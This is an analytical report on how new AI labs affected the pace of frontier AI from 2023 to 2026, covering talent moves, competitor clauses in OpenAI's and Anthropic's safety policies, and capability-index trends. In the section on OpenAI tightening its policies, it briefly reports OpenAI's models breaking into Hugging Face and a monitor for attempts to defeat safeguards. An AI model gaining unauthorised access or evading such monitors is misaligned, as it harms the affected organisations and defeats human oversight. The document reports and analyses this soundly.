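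As far as outsiders can tell, SSI kept the promise for two years. In July 2026 it had no product or revenue, and Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) notes that it had never given a public demonstration. Sutskever was open about this with investors. In November 2025, when SSI was valued at $32 billion, he said on a podcast that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them, but he did not promise that they would lead to a breakthrough or to revenue.

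That July, Nvidia bought a stake in SSI. Neither company published the price, but one person briefed on the deal put it at $5 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI said the money would increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. SSI will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which OpenAI is also deploying, so it now competes with OpenAI for new chips.

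Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Nvidia's joint announcement, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), says that Nvidia agreed to the partnership after getting "rare access" to SSI's research, and repeats that SSI has one goal and one product. SSI had therefore raised a very large sum by showing its work to a supplier instead of selling anything to customers, which spares it from product deadlines for now. But Nvidia sells the chips SSI wants to run, and because SSI has just multiplied its computing costs, it will probably need to show somebody results before it can raise the next few billion dollars.

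A month later SSI seemed about to release a model. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) collected the clues. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that SSI planned to publish its first model in August. Then Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it, and his firm owns part of SSI, so he had a reason to praise the model if it was SSI's. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also suggested that a launch might be near. In Globes' Hebrew edition, גלעד's *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (2026) reported that the product was meant to overcome the limited memory of current models and let them adapt to each user in real time. In late October Singh still described SSI by its single goal and mentioned no model.

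Such a release could break SSI's promise, depending on how one reads it. SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab, and i-SCOOP takes this to rule out intermediate models sold to pay for research. The founding statement is less strict and rules out only the distraction of product cycles. Releasing one model when the research was ready would fit that wording, but releasing a new version every few months to keep up with OpenAI would not.

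Keeping the promise would not make SSI slow, either. In the same statement, the company says it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stays ahead. Without customers, SSI has one less reason to hurry, but it may still want to reach superintelligence before anyone else. SSI publishes almost nothing, so outsiders can't check whether safety is ahead.

### Researchers who leave, and some who come back

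SSI put pressure on OpenAI before releasing anything. OpenAI offered retention bonuses to stop researchers from joining Sutskever, which is the clearest known case of an incumbent changing its plans because of a startup lab. But OpenAI did not visibly speed up a model release or reduce testing because of SSI. Meta tried to buy SSI and, when that failed, hired Gross.

There is also a good argument that startup labs slow the leaders down by spreading their best people across many companies. Elise Stern of Eurazeo, a French venture firm that backed AMI, told CNBC that companies in a race take a narrower view and leave a gap for new research. Alexander Joël-Carbonell of HV Capital similarly thought commercial pressure left researchers less freedom to work on anything but language models. One reason Dean gave for leaving Google was that everyone at a small company can work on one thing. If people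 who feel this way leave to work on long shots, the large labs have fewer people to finish the next release. Stern and Joël-Carbonell invest in startups and naturally favor this account, but it fits the reasons several founders have given.

Google is the most striking example. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly met Dean and his three co-founders several times to persuade them to stay, but they announced Discovery Loop on 5 August 2026. The same day, Alphabet reorganised its AI division, and Demis Hassabis gave up his main management role. According to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), several leaders of the Gemini model, including Dean, left the company.

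Google's flagship version of the newest Gemini, due in June, was still unreleased then. The model was already late before the four founders left, so the delay isn't good evidence that departures slow a lab. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, had reported in June that DeepMind was releasing models more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. People could have left because the lab was falling behind. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were ahead of Google, each hired a prominent Google researcher.

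Leaving also doesn't always break up a team. Discovery Loop's founders, who had worked together for between 14 and 30 years, left together. Flapping Airplanes mostly hires people who would otherwise have started a PhD or joined a trading firm, so it adds researchers to the field without taking many from other labs. Universities lose people as a result. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist who had just raised $50 million for a startup lab, Inception, said he had not seen so much turnover in academia in his decade of teaching. He warned that it might become harder to train the next generation.

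Several founders of Thinking Machines left soon after starting it. Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. During those months the lab was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, roughly four times its earlier one. The departures alarmed investors, who began to question founders more closely about why they were starting a lab. Dave Munichiello of GV, which backed Flapping Airplanes, wants to know whether founders are in it for ten years or have "four houses that they need to pay".

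OpenAI lost Zoph and Metz to a startup only temporarily, though Metz later left again for Meta. Their return weakens the argument that new labs permanently scatter talent, since a large lab with money and chips can win people back when a startup disappoints them. But it may strengthen the argument about pay, because researchers who expect their old employer to take them back risk less by leaving and can therefore ask for more to stay.

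### Whether a startup could find a faster method

A startup lab would affect the pace of AI most if it found a much better way to build models, and Discovery Loop is trying to find one. In each of its "improvement loops", AI agents propose a change, run an experiment, evaluate the result and use it to decide what to try next. The company is applying these loops first to its own machine-learning algorithms and plans to extend them to chip design, biology, drug discovery and materials.

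Dean wrote on 2 December that Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 of these loops since August, or roughly 40 a day, with a team of 43. He also claimed that the company's productivity per person was at least ten times what its staff had seen elsewhere. He did not say how he measured productivity or how many loops had improved anything. His co-founder Quoc Le has been more cautious, saying that large models are not yet good at proposing truly new ideas worth testing. At first, people and AI will propose the ideas together.

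If the method works, Google may well share in the benefits. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop's seed round, and Google is to supply its cloud computing. Alphabet also owns part of SSI, which used Google's chips until the deal with Nvidia. When LeCun left Meta, it said it planned to work with his new company. An incumbent that owns part of a startup and rents it computers loses less if the startup succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. It might also be among the first to use the new method.

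## Safety testing and safety policies under competition, 2025 to 2026

Pressure from rivals could do the most harm in safety testing, because a rushed lab can save weeks by testing less and its customers may never notice. Outsiders also have a harder time finding out how carefully a lab tests a model than what it pays its researchers. The evidence comes mainly from people who talked to reporters and from labs' written policies on when they may release a dangerous model.

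### OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the FT spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, who also described fewer resources and less thorough work. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

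Testers need time to work out how to bring out a model's most dangerous capabilities. They try different prompts, give it tools and check whether it can help with, for example, a biological weapon. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw out its capabilities.

When a reporter asked about the FT story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a new version of the company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It is dated 15 April, four days after the story and one day before the release of o3. In it, OpenAI explains that reasoning methods let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and needs tests that keep up. Each new frontier model goes through automated tests with preset warning scores. Slower work, such as attacks by human experts or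 laboratory studies, follows if the Safety Advisory Group asks for it.

This explains part of the change. Automated tests take less time whatever competitors do, and a model that improves on a previously tested OpenAI model may need less testing than GPT-4 did. But this doesn't explain why the human testers had so few days, and OpenAI could have released models less often.

News reports disagree about which rivals led OpenAI to shorten its testing. City AM named Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) pointed to open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. Neither quoted anyone at OpenAI blaming a particular competitor. DeepSeek is plausible, given Altman's promise in January to bring releases forward, but OpenAI also had to keep ahead of Google and Anthropic. There is good evidence that testing got shorter and that testers felt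 rushed, but very little about which companies OpenAI was racing.

### When OpenAI may relax a safeguard

The same framework contains a competitor clause, which lets a lab relax a safeguard because of what rivals do. It applies to models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of this kind, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

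Under the clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and provide information to show that they are. The shorter account in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only a rival's release, so the framework itself allows the change in slightly more circumstances.

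Suppose a new lab releases a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and its only safeguard is refusing such requests, which users can easily get around. OpenAI might then drop an identity check on users of a similar model, because anyone who wanted the weapon could use the new lab's model instead. This argument is reasonable if the two models are equally capable, but weaker if OpenAI's is better or reaches many more people. And if several labs each drop a safeguard because they think their own contribution to the risk is small, the combined increase in risk could still be large.

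The clause would require OpenAI to stay more careful than the other lab, but it would allow that lab's standard to replace OpenAI's own as the minimum.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. No outside body has to confirm that a rival has been careless.

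OpenAI has apparently never used the clause, since it would have had to announce this and there is no known announcement. But rivals can also influence its decisions less visibly, because the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. The clause's three conditions do not apply to this step, so a careless release by another company could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without any formal adjustment.

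The April 2025 version remained in use well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach when publishing a separate framework for complying with Californian and European rules. In August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 thresholds in September, when Astra's hacking ability made it the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical.

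Some changes to the framework had nothing to do with rivals. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, highlighted that it no longer covers mass manipulation. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would deal with it. That decision is debatable, but it is not evidence of competitive pressure.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

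Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy's central promise was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what other labs did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, removed the company's commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

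Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for models that could help well-resourced groups create new biological weapons. Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to identify the most worrying threats for policymakers. It recommends that the industry also show that such groups are unlikely to cause a catastrophe even by stealing the model, which would probably require security against very capable hackers. Anthropic would no longer have to stop if it fell short of this industry-wide standard.

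Anthropic also committed to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. OpenAI starts from a strict rule and may relax it if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts from a looser rule and promises to do more if its rivals are careful. The difference matters most when neither company knows how well a competitor protects its models, because OpenAI then has to keep its safeguards but Anthropic has no extra obligation.

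Anthropic decides for itself whether the benefits of a model justify its risks. It has to explain its reasoning in a report every three to six months, and aims to have outside experts review them. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the new version of the company's policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The old promise was therefore less firm than many people believed, but it still mattered because Anthropic would have had to change its policy publicly before breaking that promise.

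This is the clearest case of competition changing a safety rule, because Anthropic weakened a promise and gave other labs' behaviour as its reason in writing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The executive's statement goes a little further than the policy, which refers to rivals with weak protections as well as fast ones.

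A policy can also loosen without mentioning rivals. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied its rules on new biological weapons to models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Version 3.4 (2026), in force from 8 July, applies them to models that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists such a project would otherwise need to recruit. The new definition is more precise, but a model could meet the old one without meeting the new one. Anthropic still wrote in July that the situation it feared had not arisen.

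### Which rivals the policies would respond to

In these passages, OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI model developer" and Anthropic to other relevant developers. The passages don't mention nationality, so xAI and DeepSeek would count equally if they were equally capable.

The two policies would probably be triggered by different rivals. OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor lacks comparable safeguards, which is easiest with open-weight models because anyone can download and test them. This suggests that Chinese labs would trigger its policy first, although an American open-weight model such as Meta's Muse Spark Open would be just as easy to test. A closed model like Grok is harder to judge from outside, particularly if its maker publishes little about its tests.

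For Anthropic, the distance to the nearest competitor matters more. The newsletter Transformer reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek were several months behind, but OpenAI was usually close enough to overtake Anthropic with its next release.

### The safety record of xAI and Meta

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the document in which a lab describes how it tested a model. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". Both worked for competitors, but Marks conceded that the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems. In his view, those labs at least did some testing and published what they found.

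xAI published a model card and a risk management framework the next month. That was late, since users already had the model, but it suggests that criticism can have some effect on a newcomer. It did not prevent the later scandal over sexualised images that Grok made.

Meta published a safety framework in early 2025, before it set up its superintelligence lab. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Meta and xAI a D each in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Zhipu failed. The grades predate xAI's framework and the first model from Meta's new lab, so they are weak evidence of either company's conduct in 2026. Meta's record in 2026 includes its failed arrangement with Virtue AI, whose safety team left within months.

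Meta has also held a model back. In September 2026 ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown. The delay helped his case that companies could show restraint without one. Still, Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic and had spent heavily to catch up, so it had a strong reason to release the model quickly.

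### Whether carelessness spread

Many people worry that a careless entrant will lower everyone's standards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes this danger as a collective action problem, in which all the labs would be better off if they cooperated on safety but each believes it is in its own interest not to. This is a sensible account of the labs' incentives, but it does not establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic has copied xAI.

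To show that, we would need an incumbent to drop a precaution after an entrant had skipped it, and preferably some evidence that the entrant was the reason. OpenAI shortened its tests and wrote its competitor clause in April 2025, three months before xAI released Grok 4, so neither change could have been an imitation of that model. Earlier versions of Grok might have influenced OpenAI, but they trailed OpenAI's models, and nobody has produced evidence of such influence.

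Anthropic changed its policy seven months after Grok 4's release, so the timing is more consistent with imitation. But Anthropic's explanation counts against it. If Anthropic had thought xAI was already forcing it to choose between safety and keeping up, it could have said so to defend an unpopular decision. Instead, it wrote that no such situation had arisen. Anthropic changed its policy because of the possibility of a careless rival, and no particular release is known to have prompted the change.

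OpenAI tightened its safety policies in the summer of 2026, when competition was closer than in 2025. Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 had just come near the leading models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company slowed its training and required tighter isolation for code its models run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system that looks for signs of unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes.

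The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. OpenAI was therefore using a good part of its servers for safety when it was short of them, and it wrote that the wider security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that safety requirements slow its releases. An accident at OpenAI affected the company's precautions more visibly than any new entrant's example did.

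Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI weakened its safety work in the same months. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites an FT report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack. OpenAI disputes this. The reported reason was to simplify the company before it sold shares to the public. If so, the pressure more likely came from investors than from xAI or Meta.

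There is good evidence that xAI behaved badly, but so far no comparable evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic followed its example. This doesn't rule out imitation, because an executive who wants a shorter test can remind colleagues that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and kept its customers, and that conversation might never become public.

### The race to the top

Some people at the labs hope for the opposite, a "race to the top" in which a safety-minded company shows that a precaution is practical and others adopt it. Anthropic, once a newcomer, is the best example, because OpenAI later adopted some of its methods. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI requires one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work, and acknowledges in a footnote that these parallel Anthropic's policy. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping shape its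 criteria for which dangers to track.

These footnotes are stronger evidence that labs imitate one another than any evidence found that they are careless. However, the footnotes show only that labs copied documents, and a lab with good documents can still test poorly. OpenAI adopted the two reports in the same month that its testers complained of having only days to test.

Labs can also copy loopholes. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's policy always allowed for rivals that did not match it, Anthropic had a form of competitor clause before OpenAI did. OpenAI does not credit Anthropic for the clause, and both companies could have thought of it independently. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to give up its unconditional promise also makes it easier for any other lab to drop one, since Anthropic was the company best known for such a promise.

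In its charter, quoted by Felstead, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has shown no sign of doing this for Anthropic, which might seem an obvious candidate. The two companies have cooperated on a smaller scale, by testing each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Felstead lists Meta, but not xAI, as a member of the Frontier Model Forum, through which large developers share safety information.

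Anthropic's example may have its most lasting effect on the law. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's rules to frameworks like Anthropic's. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so xAI has to keep one even if competitors and critics could not persuade it to. California has much less power over a lab in Beijing that publishes its model weights.

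## Whether progress sped up after each entry, 2023 to 2026

If the new competitors sped up the whole field, the best models should have improved faster after those competitors arrived. The events to check are xAI's launch in July 2023, its Colossus data centre in September 2024, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Meta's superintelligence lab in June 2025.

### How to measure the pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index, also used to measure how far Chinese models lag, drew on more than 50 benchmarks and covered 168 models in the summer of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Not every model is tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

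A point on this scale does not represent a fixed amount of capability. *General capability*, a forum essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If the best score rises twice as fast as before, the models have improved faster, but not necessarily twice as fast. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running some tests itself.

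METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a more intuitive measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR figures collected by Epoch AI, GPT-4's time horizon was about five minutes and GPT-5's was more than two hours.

This measure works less well for the newest models. Globaia puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, but notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was already very uncertain, at just under five hours with a range from under two hours to more than 20. The index is therefore the better guide for 2026.

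### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked at the best score at each moment between December 2021 and December 2025. Two connected straight lines fitted the data better than one, with the bend on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend and by 15.5 points a year after it.

The date is uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of its data, 90% of the bends fell between March 2023 and August 2024. That range ends before Colossus, R1 and Meta's new lab. It includes the founding of xAI, but xAI had no model near the frontier in 2024, and other labs had lost only a few researchers to it. On METR's measure, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. That is a month after xAI announced Colossus, too soon for a rival to have built and trained anything in response.

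Epoch AI links both accelerations to reasoning models. April 2024 looks too early for that, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September. The early date is probably a result of the method, which fits two connected lines to the scores. o1-mini beat the previous record by more than six points, and connected lines can only approximate such a jump if the slope increases before it. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the top score among non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 until early 2025.

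### Before and after each entry

The table shows how much the best score rose in the 12 months before and the 12 months after each date. The figures for xAI's launch come from Epoch AI's earlier data, which include models from before 2023. The other figures come from its September 2026 data.

| Entry | Rise in the year before | Rise in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's launch, July 2023 | 7.2 points | 4.2 points |
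| Colossus, early September 2024 | 3.8 points | 20.0 points |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 16.5 points | 12.4 points |
| Meta's lab, end of June 2025 | 17.5 points | 15.0 points |

Progress was slower after three of the four entries. It appears much faster after xAI announced Colossus, but most of the difference comes from one model, o1-mini, which OpenAI released only days after the announcement and must have trained earlier. If the comparison starts just after o1-mini's release instead, the rise is 10.5 points in the year before and 13.4 in the year after.

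For the same reason, the figures don't show that R1 slowed anyone down. The year before R1 happened to include both o1-mini and o1.

Meta's entry allows the fairest comparison, because reasoning models led the index both before and after it. There is no visible jump in the best scores after Meta's hiring campaign. The best score rose 14.6 points a year from o1-mini to o3-pro, the leader when Meta set up its lab, and 15.0 points in the year after o3-pro. Epoch AI has since given GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167, a rise of about 16 points a year from GPT-5. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to records up to June, had projected about 165 for that date, with a likely range of 162 to 171.

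Such comparisons have to use the same edition of an index on both sides of a date. Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index is the main alternative to Epoch AI's, published three versions within about a week in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did not change between versions, but TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led by 66 to 61 on the first and by 57 to 55 on the second, and that the two tied at 53 on the third.

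### Which labs set the records

The next table lists every model that held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-4 until Epoch AI compiled its data on 1 September 2026.

| Release date | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 |
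| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 |
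| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |

OpenAI set 13 of these 18 records, Anthropic three and Google two. OpenAI then regained the record with GPT-6 Astra. xAI, Meta, the startup labs and the Chinese labs set none.

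GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days. No model since has held it for 100, and Epoch AI puts the median at about seven weeks. The lead has passed to another company only nine times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says it "changed hands" 17 times, but the 17 changes in the table include eight in which OpenAI overtook itself. Some of the changes between companies are also too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record.

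Labs were probably under more pressure, as the shorter leads might suggest, but the new competitors did not end any of those leads. A lab also sets more records when it releases smaller improvements more often, even if it has no close competitor.

Grok 4 came closest to joining the list. xAI released it in July 2025, and it scored 146.9 to o3-pro's 147.5, well within the margin of error. It did lead on METR's measure, with a time horizon of 110 minutes to o3's 91, until Claude Opus 4.1 reached 114 minutes less than four weeks later. The plausible range for Grok 4 is 48 minutes to almost four hours, so even that lead is doubtful. Still, it is fair to say that xAI was level with the best labs for about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

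After that, xAI fell behind again. Grok 4.5 was nearly nine points below the record when it came out in July 2026, and Grok 4.6 was about six points below it in August. Meta's first Muse Spark was six points behind in April. At 14 points a year, six points is about five months of progress. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the strongest challenger that summer. It scored 157.3 in July, higher than any xAI or Meta model in Epoch AI's data.

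Thinking Machines Lab released two models called Inkling in July 2026. The better one scored 150.2, level with GPT-5 from a year earlier.

Meta has done a little better on the Artificial Analysis index. In September its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, against 47 for OpenAI's two-month-old GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was still behind four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead continued to change hands among the incumbents in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

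### OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025. Google followed five days later with Gemini 3 Pro, which took the record on Epoch AI's index by almost three points, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Altman declared an internal "code red" because of the competition and fast-tracked a model codenamed Garlic. OpenAI released that model as GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

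If Bloomberg is right, OpenAI moved a frontier release forward because of its rivals, which meets the test for racing pressure. Altman also promised to bring releases forward after DeepSeek's R1, but nobody has identified one that he moved. Google and Anthropic prompted the code red. Gemini 3 probably mattered most, since it took the top position from OpenAI, while Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

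GPT-5.2 Pro retook the record for OpenAI after 23 days. By the companies' own figures, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 remained just behind Opus 4.5 on a standard coding test.

It is less clear how much time OpenAI gained. Buntz doesn't give the original release date. OpenAI could hardly have trained such a model from scratch in 23 days, so GPT-5.2 must have been well advanced when Gemini 3 appeared, and the code red probably brought its release forward by weeks, not many months. His article also doesn't establish whether OpenAI saved that time by testing less.

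The evidence is weaker for a similar sequence in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* called Fable 5.2 a "resounding response" after Google's Gemini 4 models. Anthropic also charged less for it than for Fable 5.1. But the article contains no evidence that Anthropic changed its schedule or price because of Google. Anthropic was also about to go public, which was a good reason to have a strong new model regardless of Google.

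The code red suggests that a rival, old or new, puts the most pressure on other labs when it takes the lead. By that standard, xAI had one chance to alarm OpenAI with a model, when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later, but there is no comparable report that it hurried the release.

### Spending and training compute

The change in spending is clearer than any change in measured progress. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than their capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025.

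Meta's own spending accounts for roughly a fifth of the increase, using the midpoint of its latest forecast. The other three companies' spending still rises by about 73%. Meta may have encouraged them to build more, but they also rent computers to other companies, and Anthropic's shortage of servers shows how quickly demand for rented computers was growing. No published document links any of their budgets to Meta or xAI.

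One entrant, xAI, did have a large effect on the size of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which is 24 times as many and amounts to nearly fourfold growth a year. Its estimate for GPT-5, which beat Grok 4 a month later, is about 6.6 × 10²⁵, less than a seventh of the Grok 4 figure. Epoch AI labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even the top of its range for GPT-5 is less than half its figure for Grok 4.

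xAI increased the compute used to train the largest known model but did not raise the best score. If a rival had responded with an equally large run, progress might have sped up, or the rival might have wasted a lot of money. OpenAI seems to have gained more from better methods.

### Other reasons for faster progress

Reasoning models best explain the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, "seemingly driven by reasoning models". DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released the two 25 days apart. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took about 18% more compute in total than V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, a gain equal to nearly half a year of progress at the frontier. Competition can't explain that difference, because the same lab built both models with the same staff and chips. But competition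 may have influenced how quickly other labs adopted the method.

More compute must have helped too, since reinforcement learning and larger models both need chips, but OpenAI was planning much bigger clusters before Colossus existed.

AI itself may have begun to speed up the research. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, and Globaia summarises its estimate as a doubling of the company's pace of progress. METR warned that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. The underlying trend used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and included unreleased models, so outsiders can't easily check it. If the estimate is right, AI's contribution to research could explain part of the speed of late 2026 without any new competitor. But it can't explain the bend of 2024, because the best models could then only handle tasks of less than ten minutes.

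The most serious objection to the before-and-after comparison is that a new lab takes time to affect its rivals. If OpenAI and Google reacted only to Meta's first frontier model, which came out in October 2026, the effect would show up in 2027. But rivals can react before a new lab releases a model, as OpenAI did when it raised pay in the summer of 2025. xAI has also been competing for more than three years.

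### How large an effect could stay hidden

If a new competitor made every lab 10% faster, the best score would rise by 15.4 points in a year instead of 14. Epoch AI's margin of error for Claude Fable 5 alone is about three points in either direction, so nobody could detect the extra 1.4 points. Yet those 1.4 points are about five weeks of progress, which could be as much as OpenAI gained from its code red.

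The effect also depends on whether the pressure speeds up releases or research. If labs only release finished models a month sooner, the best score goes up once by a little over a point and then rises at the old rate. If they do research 10% faster, the gain grows every year and reaches about four points after three years. That larger gain would be easier to detect if nothing else had changed, but in those three years labs also invented reasoning models and multiplied their computing power.

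A very large effect is easier to rule out. If Meta's campaign had raised the pace of progress by half, the best score would have gained about 22 points in the following year, but it gained 15. Even this conclusion assumes that progress would otherwise have continued at its earlier rate. Labs may have been running out of easy improvements by 2025, and if so, they would have needed more money and more pressure just to maintain that rate.

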